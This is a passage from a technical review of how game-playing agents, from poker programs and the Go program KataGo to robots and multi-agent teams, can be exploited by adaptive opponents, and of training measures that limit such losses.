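| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card grouping | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind (mbb), even after allowing for chance. They would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The opponent's adaptation alone causes this catastrophic loss.

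The competition could not reveal these weaknesses because programs that approximate optimal play in their own simplified games are not designed to exploit each other. Their matches resemble the trials against a fixed opponent in Kuhn poker. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

### Grouped cards and missing bets

Most of the competition programs' losses seem to come from grouping cards. When local best response used only bets that the Hyperborean programs had planned for, so that no translation was necessary, it still won 4,743 mbb from the 2013 version and 4,789 mbb from the 2014 version. Adding other bet sizes increased its winnings against the 2013 version by about 7% and did not increase them against the 2014 version.

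The missing bets may still have done harm. All these figures are lower bounds, and a tester that already wins heavily from one weakness may gain little more from another.

The program without card grouping is a cleaner test of restricted actions, because it distinguished every hand but its strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Even with this restriction and stacks of 100 big blinds instead of the usual 200, solving the game took about 14 years of processor time.

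If both players could use only those four actions, an exact best response would win 90 mbb per hand. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403, more than 25 times as much. Soft translation reduced this only to 1,981. Local best response still won 1,849 when it could only fold, call, go all-in, or bet the minimum or two, four or eight times the pot.

This test does not show how much of the loss comes from bets the program couldn't make and how much from bets it didn't anticipate.

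### Solving the game during play

DeepStack, a poker program by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), helps separate the two explanations. It makes a new calculation at every decision instead of computing a complete plan in advance. Each calculation starts from the actual pot and public cards, so DeepStack never has to translate an opponent's bet.

It tracks the probability that it holds each possible hand, given its own earlier actions, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. It then solves the next small part of the game, using a neural network to estimate what happens beyond that. This takes less than five seconds on a single graphics card.

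DeepStack beat 33 professional players by an average of 486 mbb per hand, adjusted for luck, over 44,852 hands. Local best response lost at least 383 mbb per hand to DeepStack in every setting.

DeepStack still considers only a few bet sizes. When Moravčík and colleagues limited DeepStack's next bet to pot-sized or all-in, local best response lost 479 mbb. Having few bet sizes evidently did not make DeepStack vulnerable to the attack that beat the program without card grouping, so that program more likely lost because it misread its opponent's bets.

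Local best response can also miss weaknesses. It lost 536 mbb to the program without card grouping when both used the same four actions, although a true best response would have won 90 mbb. Its loss to DeepStack therefore doesn't prove that DeepStack is hard to exploit. A proof shows that DeepStack's method can come arbitrarily close to optimal play, but the proof assumes that the calculation considers every possible bet. DeepStack leaves out most bets to save time.

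### Why re-solving needs care

Solving part of a game separately can make a player exploitable. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrate this with a version of matching pennies in which the player who wants a match earns 1 for matching heads and 2 for matching tails. Both players should choose heads two-thirds of the time, which earns the matching player 2/3 on average.

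Suppose the matching player re-solves the decision assuming the opponent has chosen heads with probability 2/3. Heads and tails then both earn 2/3, so the solution could be to always play tails. An opponent who notices will always play heads, and the matching player will earn nothing. As with the queen's call in Kuhn poker, two actions that earn the same against an optimal opponent are not equally safe.

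The usual remedy is to calculate the new strategy as if the opponent could choose, at the start of the part being solved, between playing on and accepting the amount it could have won against the original strategy. The new strategy must then make playing on worth no more to the opponent than that amount. If the calculation is exact, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the original.

Kubicek and colleagues extend this technique to policy gradients, so that a neural network can keep training during a game. They also prove that penalizing departures from the original strategy limits how much more exploitable the player can become, but the limit applies only if the player re-solves the whole game. In Battleship, a player with this extra training won more than 80% of games against one without it.

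### Poker programs in 2026

Solving during play has also produced much better results against older programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial program that works this way and that beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands.

They also used it to test language models. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand, about a quarter of what a player who always folded lost in the same test. But before the first public cards, it re-raised only with its very best hands, a pattern an observant opponent could exploit. The opponent program does not adapt, so a model loses chips to it for actions that are bad against optimal play, but not for choosing reasonable actions too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues point out this limitation and consider the language models likely to be highly exploitable.

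Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, tried to remove fixed bet sizes. Their network draws each bet from a mixture of bell curves and learns their centers and widths. After four days of training, it played about even with Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb per hand over 900,000 hands.

Local best response lost 1,623 mbb per hand to this network. As with DeepStack, this does not prove that the network is hard to exploit, because the program without card grouping also beat local best response in one test, then lost heavily once local best response could use other bet sizes.

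*Abstraction Agent* (2026) used language models to decide which features of a hand matter when grouping cards. In two late-game situations from no-limit hold'em, the resulting groups cut exploitability by up to 62% compared with a standard grouping by hand strength.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues propose an alternative, approximate best response, which trains a neural network to beat one fixed program and combines it with a search of possible future moves. During the search, the network can look up how the program would respond.

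Neither the learned opponent nor local best response is always better. In a version of no-limit hold'em with four actions, the learned opponent won 99% of the maximum from a player who chose at random, and local best response won 65%. Against a player who always called, the learned opponent won 69% and local best response won 99%. Local best response had an advantage there because it calculates on the assumption that the other player will call.

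Researchers can also use a learned opponent to measure a program's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that trained opponents won about 1.0 units per round, out of a possible 2, against an agent early in its training on Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and about 0.25 later. The agent had become harder to exploit, at least for that type of opponent.

Failure to find a weakness is hard to interpret. Timbers and colleagues could train an opponent to beat an early version of their chess program, but not later versions. They suspect the opponent never beat the later versions by chance, so it had no wins to learn from. In Go, they found an effective attack that led a strong program to pass at the wrong moment and lose under the scoring rules that computers use.

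### A superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information or bet sizes. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. An optimal player would not need to randomize. In the following experiments, both sides could initially make any legal move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

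The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, much like the attack that Timbers and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. This mask stopped the attack and left KataGo about as strong as before. The masked version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmasked version, with neither side searching. Removing an action that a program uses badly can therefore make the program safer.

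But a new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. This adversary won more than 97% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's rating against ordinary opponents therefore did not predict that it would lose nearly every game to this one. Human experts have also learned to use the adversary's strategy to beat KataGo and several other Go programs.

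A player can thus lose catastrophically even with all its actions available. Like the first player in Kuhn poker who can call but always folds, KataGo had better moves but did not play them. Its network was also frozen, so it could not adapt to what the adversary learned.

### Defences that worked until the next attack

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to include examples of the attack in KataGo's training. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's.

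They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack examples, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Attack examples, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack examples, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
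| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table combines results from several adversaries, so it does not show the effect of search on any single attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. The 42% win rate came from a different adversary.

The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them, and they worked much better against attacks the program had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous adversary when it searched 256 positions per move. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring of captured stones. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but learning to counter one did not reliably help KataGo counter the next.

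Training the adversaries in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and the adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too. A program that always plays against a copy of itself may rarely reach the positions in which it blunders, since the copy has the same weakness. Training against a more varied population of opponents might help.

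The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not measure how well later versions would resist attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method intended to find a policy's weaknesses with less computation. It searches directly for game situations in which the policy makes mistakes, without training an adversary.

Attacks also need to suit the defence they test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 versions of an attack on six defences in single-agent tasks. The strongest 5% of attacks on one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% on another. A defence may therefore resist an attack tuned to another defence and still fail against one tuned to it.

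## Training and design measures that limit the loss

Against a fully adapted opponent, training can at best bring a restricted player up to the value of the restricted game. To raise that value, a designer has to keep, restore or add useful actions.

Several tests of possible defences used a first player in Kuhn poker who could only check and fold. Training cannot help that player, so these tests could not have shown a benefit.

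### General-purpose measures

An entropy bonus rewards a learner for varying its choices. Kujur tested three bonus sizes in Kuhn poker after removing all the first player's bets and calls. The payoff stayed between −0.923 and −0.926, compared with −0.927 without a bonus. The restriction left the first player only one action in each situation, so it could not vary its choices. The bonus might not have helped a player with more options either, because Kujur's formula adds the same amount to every action in a given situation and so hardly affects which one the learner prefers.

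Kujur also tested policy-space response oracles (PSRO), again allowing the first player only to check and fold. PSRO keeps a population of strategies for each side. In each round, it finds the equilibrium among the strategies collected so far, trains a best response to that equilibrium and adds the response to the population.

| Population size | First player's payoff |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.275 |
| 5 | −0.418 |
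| 15 | −0.598 |
| Ordinary self-play | −0.927 |

The player's payoff gets worse as the population grows, although Kujur writes that it improves. The payoff is −(2b + q)/3, where b and q are how often the opponent bets a jack and a queen. Between populations of 3 and 15, 2b + q rose from about 0.8 to 1.8, out of a possible 3, so the opponent was getting closer to betting every hand.

The population therefore only left the opponent less well adapted than self-play did, and did not itself protect the restricted player. With exact best responses, PSRO would find in a single round that betting every hand is best. A player also usually cannot choose how its opponent trains.

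Two other measures prepare an agent for missing actions in general. Action dropout makes actions unavailable at random during training, and a random mask ensemble trains the agent under a collection of random masks. Kujur tested both in Leduc hold'em against an attacker that learned which actions to remove.

| Training | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|
| Standard | −2.45 ± 0.60 |
| Action dropout | −1.82 ± 0.31 |
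| Random mask ensemble | −2.64 ± 0.54 |

Dropout may have helped a little, but its error range overlaps with that of standard training. The mask ensemble made no clear difference. Even with dropout, the victim lost almost twice as much as a player who folds every hand.

Kujur plausibly concludes that preparing for random gaps is not enough when an attacker chooses them. But the value of the game under these masks is unknown, so better training might not have helped either.

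### Training with the restriction in place

Training helps more when the remaining actions are good enough to win with. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with safety filters, which check each action an agent proposes and change it if it could lead to a failure. In effect, the filter removes unsafe actions, so the agent plays a restricted game.

The test was a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2-by-3-meter field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was approaching faster counts as the cause.

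The training has two stages:

1. An adversary tries to make the robot fail. The robot learns a fallback policy that keeps it safe, and a second network learns to judge whether an action is safe.
2. The robots learn to play the game with the filter switched on. If a robot proposes an unsafe action, the filter searches for a similar safe one and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

The robot then keeps the same filter in competition.

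Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one, does not make the robot exploitable by safe opponents. If two filtered robots reach an equilibrium, the actions they carry out also form an equilibrium of the original game, provided that both keep to safe actions. This is because the filter leaves the actions of any safe policy unchanged. If a robot could do better by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could do the same in the filtered game, so the robots would not have been in equilibrium.

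The theorem assumes that both players stay safe. An action counts as safe only if it keeps the robot out of danger whatever the opponent does. A reckless opponent has more actions to choose from, and the theorem does not limit what it could gain from them. The robot could therefore be exploitable in the full game, even though it has zero exploitability in the game between safe players.

In simulation, the robot trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games against the other methods, and the best of the others won 56.0%. Wu and colleagues also compared how each robot did against its strongest opponent in the tournament. That opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11% of games for their robot and by 54% to 75% for the others. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the robot also did well against players that took risks.

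These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, because nobody trained an opponent to beat the finished robot. KataGo also looked nearly unbeatable until researchers trained an adversary against it.

Adding the same filter to the other robots after training was much less effective. The next table shows the results for a second version of the game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

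| Training method | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode after a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The robot that trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games in this version and stayed safe in 87.9%. The filter usually made the other four robots safer, but three of them won less often. The highest win rate among them fell by 22 percentage points, and that robot became no safer. In the original version of the game, the filter made all four safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points.

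Wu and colleagues explain that these robots had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. The reverse happened in Craftax, where an agent trained with a mask failed once the mask was removed. In both cases, the agent needed the same restriction in training and in use.

A human opponent also played ten rounds in each role against a real robot. The robot trained with the filter scored in 70% of its attacks and defended successfully in 70% of its defensive rounds. The best alternative achieved 50% and 60%, a difference of only one or two rounds. Another robot never broke a rule while defending but never stopped the human, because it wandered across the field.

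With the learned filter, the robot still broke a rule in about one simulated game in ten. Wu and colleagues do not establish how much the guarantee weakens when a filter makes mistakes.

### Choosing which faults to practice

An agent can't practice every possible fault, and practicing only the worst ones can make it too cautious. This problem arises even for robots without an opponent, and it also affects teams. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with MARTA, a method that trains a team to cope when one member malfunctions.

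MARTA adds two learning programs to the training. At each step, the Switcher decides whether a team member should malfunction and, if so, which one. The Adversary then controls that member, acting either randomly or as harmfully as possible. The Switcher tries to minimize

team reward + c × number of malfunctions,

with later steps discounted as usual. Because every malfunction costs c, the Switcher should cause one only when it expects the team to lose more than that. If c is close to zero, it can cause malfunctions all the time, which brings back the problem of excessive caution. In another version, the Switcher has a fixed budget of malfunctions instead.

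Mguni and colleagues prove that a simple form of the method converges, though the proof does not cover the neural networks they used in their experiments. The table shows the average final score (higher is better) over three training runs for teams trained with QMIX, a standard algorithm, with and without MARTA.

| Task | Without MARTA | With MARTA |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 |
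| Collecting food together | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Catching a runaway | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 |
| StarCraft battle, 3 units | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 |
| StarCraft battle, 8 units | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 |

The smaller gains are uncertain because there were only three runs. Malfunctions were equally frequent in the two StarCraft battles, but MARTA raised the score by 115% for three units and only 9% for eight. This is probably because a larger team can already cover for a faulty member.

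Choosing the faults carefully also mattered. When Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger, the team performed much worse. In the junction task, the Switcher concentrated its malfunctions at intersections, entrances and exits, where a driving error is most likely to affect others.

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that a team should prepare for mild faults as well as severe ones. A team that has practiced only against the worst possible saboteur may respond poorly to a teammate that is merely unreliable. They measure a fault's severity by how much it hurts the original team:

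severity = (normal score − score with the fault) / (normal score − worst possible score).

Kazari and Dán use a scale whose worst score is the lowest that a faulty teammate could cause. They divide it into K equal bands and train the team against the most harmful behavior in each. During play, each agent judges from its observations which kind of fault it faces.

There is also a proven bound on the loss when the agents can see the full state. If faults are divided into K bands of severity, a policy trained for band k falls short of the best response to any fault in that band by at most k/K of the range between the normal and worst scores. With five bands, the shortfall in the mildest band is at most a fifth of the range. Much of this follows from how the bands are defined, because a fault counts as mild only if the original policy already copes with it. The bound also assumes that the team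 is using the policy for the right band.

### Faults that persist

Many methods for training robust robots let the adversary change direction completely at every step. Real disturbances are often steadier, and wind that blows from the left usually keeps doing so for a while. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, model this with two limits. If pₜ is the change to the robot's action at step t, then

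- the size of pₜ is at most ε;
- the size of pₜ₊₁ − pₜ is at most ε̄.

The extra limit, ε̄, is usually set to a fifth of ε so that the disturbance can't reverse suddenly. It has no effect if ε̄ is at least 2ε.

The extra limit gives the adversary fewer options, so an ideal adversary could do no more harm with it than without it. In practice, the limit can help a learning adversary find a damaging attack by leaving fewer possibilities to search. A steady push can also be harder to withstand than one that alternates between left and right. One existing robust robot kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under steady ones.

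Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, uses PSRO to train a population of robot policies against a population of adversaries. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, GRAD scored 17% higher than the best alternative under ordinary action attacks and 40% higher under steady ones. For each method, they trained ten policies, attacked them with newly trained adversaries, and reported the median result.

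PSRO helps here because the robot still has useful actions and can learn better ways to combine them, whereas the restricted player in Kujur's poker trial had nothing to learn. GRAD's drawback is the computation needed to train successive best responses for both sides. Its proof of convergence also assumes a fixed number of separate actions, but these robots choose from a continuous range.

Kujur points out that the guarantees for MARTA and GRAD do not directly cover removed actions. GRAD limits how far each action can change, and MARTA replaces a faulty teammate's actions while the other teammates keep all of theirs. Letting the training adversary choose which actions to mask could extend both methods to removed actions.

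### Adapting without becoming exploitable

A restricted player that relearns against its current opponent can develop a new weakness, such as no longer calling with the queen in Kuhn poker.

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, reduce this risk by having the agent practice against a model of its current opponent, which it builds from ten recorded episodes. The model is trained to imitate the recorded behavior, but also to stay close to a group of five opponents from earlier training and to find weaknesses in the agent.

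Shen and How tested two agents that controlled different joints of the same simulated robot. One earned rewards when the robot moved forward and the other when it moved backward. They measured adaptation against the current opponent and robustness against another opponent that kept learning to exploit the agent. On their scale, training against the current opponent scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, while training only against the earlier group scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

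| Robot | Opponent model | Adaptation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Swimmer | Not kept close to the group | 0.67 | −0.92 |
| Ant | Full method | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Ant | Not kept close to the group | 0.76 | −0.60 |

Keeping the model close to the earlier group reduced adaptation somewhat but greatly improved robustness. Shen and How chose the method's settings partly from results against both test opponents, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

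This approach makes exploitation less likely but sets no limit on it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a strict limit for games small enough to calculate a best response. Their poker program works as follows:

1. It starts with an optimal strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in different types of situation.
2. When the counts show with enough confidence that the opponent is playing differently from an optimal player, the program builds a cautious model of the opponent.
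3. It calculates several strategies that exploit the model to different degrees.
4. Before it plays any of them, it calculates the best response to that strategy. If the strategy's exploitability exceeds a set budget, the program rejects it.

The program checks the whole strategy before playing it, so an inaccurate model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss beyond the budget. Li and Huang set the budget at 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em and tested the program against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each.

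| Method | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always play the optimal strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for proof, then exploit fully | 0.034 | Not measured |
| Exploit the model fully half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The method earned about six times as much as waiting for proof. Exploiting the model half the time earned slightly more but left the program open to losses almost 14 times the budget. Li and Huang also tested the program against an opponent that played a best response on every hand. The program lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand without a budget, but with one, its expected loss never exceeded 0.063 chips on any hand. Across 36,000 hands in three games, they found no violation of the guarantee.

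Caution limits how much the program wins, since a player who knew each opponent's exact strategy could have won 1.17 chips per hand. Small errors spread over many decisions were especially hard to confirm. Of the 12 opponents with such errors, the program began to exploit only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

The guarantee also holds only if the program can play the strategy it checked. After a fault, the program would need to calculate a new strategy from the actions still available and check it again. It could then limit its losses relative to the value of the restricted game.

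### Protecting the decisions that matter

Useful alternatives to the missing actions raise the value of the restricted game. Restoring the missing actions also works, as Kujur's recovery trial showed, but alternatives help before a repair is possible. Kujur recommends adding redundancy at the decisions with the most at stake, measured by reach times value gap, but did not test this as a defence.

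Kuhn poker is small enough to test the recommendation exactly. Suppose the designer protects one of the first player's six information sets, and an attacker can remove an action at each of the other five. The table compares Kujur's measure with the payoff after the most harmful attack on those five. The measure is calculated for optimal play in which the first player always opens with a check.

| Protected decision | Reach times value gap | Payoff after the worst attack |
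|---|---|---|
| None | | −4/3 |
| Jack, opening | 0 | −4/3 |
| Jack, facing a bet | 1/6 | −4/3 |
| Queen, opening | 1/18 | −7/6 |
| Queen, facing a bet | 0 | −7/6 |
| King, opening | 0 | −2/3 |
| King, facing a bet | 1/6 | −2/3 |

Protecting either decision with the king halves the loss, and these are the only two protections that leave the player better off than giving up. The measure misses the king's opening decision because of the same kind of tie that made it miss the danger of forcing a bet with the jack. It also ranks the jack's decision after a bet as high as the king's, although protecting that decision with the jack does not reduce the loss. The attacker can force the player to open with a bet when holding the jack, so the protected decision never comes up.

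Protecting both of the king's decisions raises the payoff only from −2/3 to −1/2. Most of the benefit comes from having one good way to play the king, so a designer with a limited budget can't assume that protecting two decisions will help twice as much as protecting one.

A more reliable way to find the important decisions is to remove actions and measure what happens:

1. List the actions that could fail together, for example because they use the same motor or software service.
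2. Remove combinations of actions as well as single ones, because some actions can substitute for each other, like the opening bet and the call in Kuhn poker.
3. Calculate the value of each restricted game. If the game is too large, retrain the agent and let an opponent adapt to it.
4. Protect or duplicate the action that prevents the largest loss, then repeat the test, because the most harmful remaining attack may now be a different one.

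Exact calculation is practical beyond Kuhn poker. Li and Huang's program took about 6.6 seconds to calculate a candidate strategy in Leduc hold'em and 3 milliseconds to find the best response to it. A similar calculation for Kujur's Leduc masks could show how much of the victims' loss better training could have prevented.

Larger systems have too many combinations to check individually, so a learned attacker can help narrow the search. MARTA's Switcher, for example, picked out the intersections in the junction task. But a learned attacker can miss the worst combinations, as Kujur's did in Kuhn poker, so its failure to find a serious weakness is only weak evidence that none exists.

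A backup action must also still be available after the fault that makes it necessary. For example, a player who can't call with the king can bet with it instead, but not if the fault prevents the player from putting any chips in the pot.
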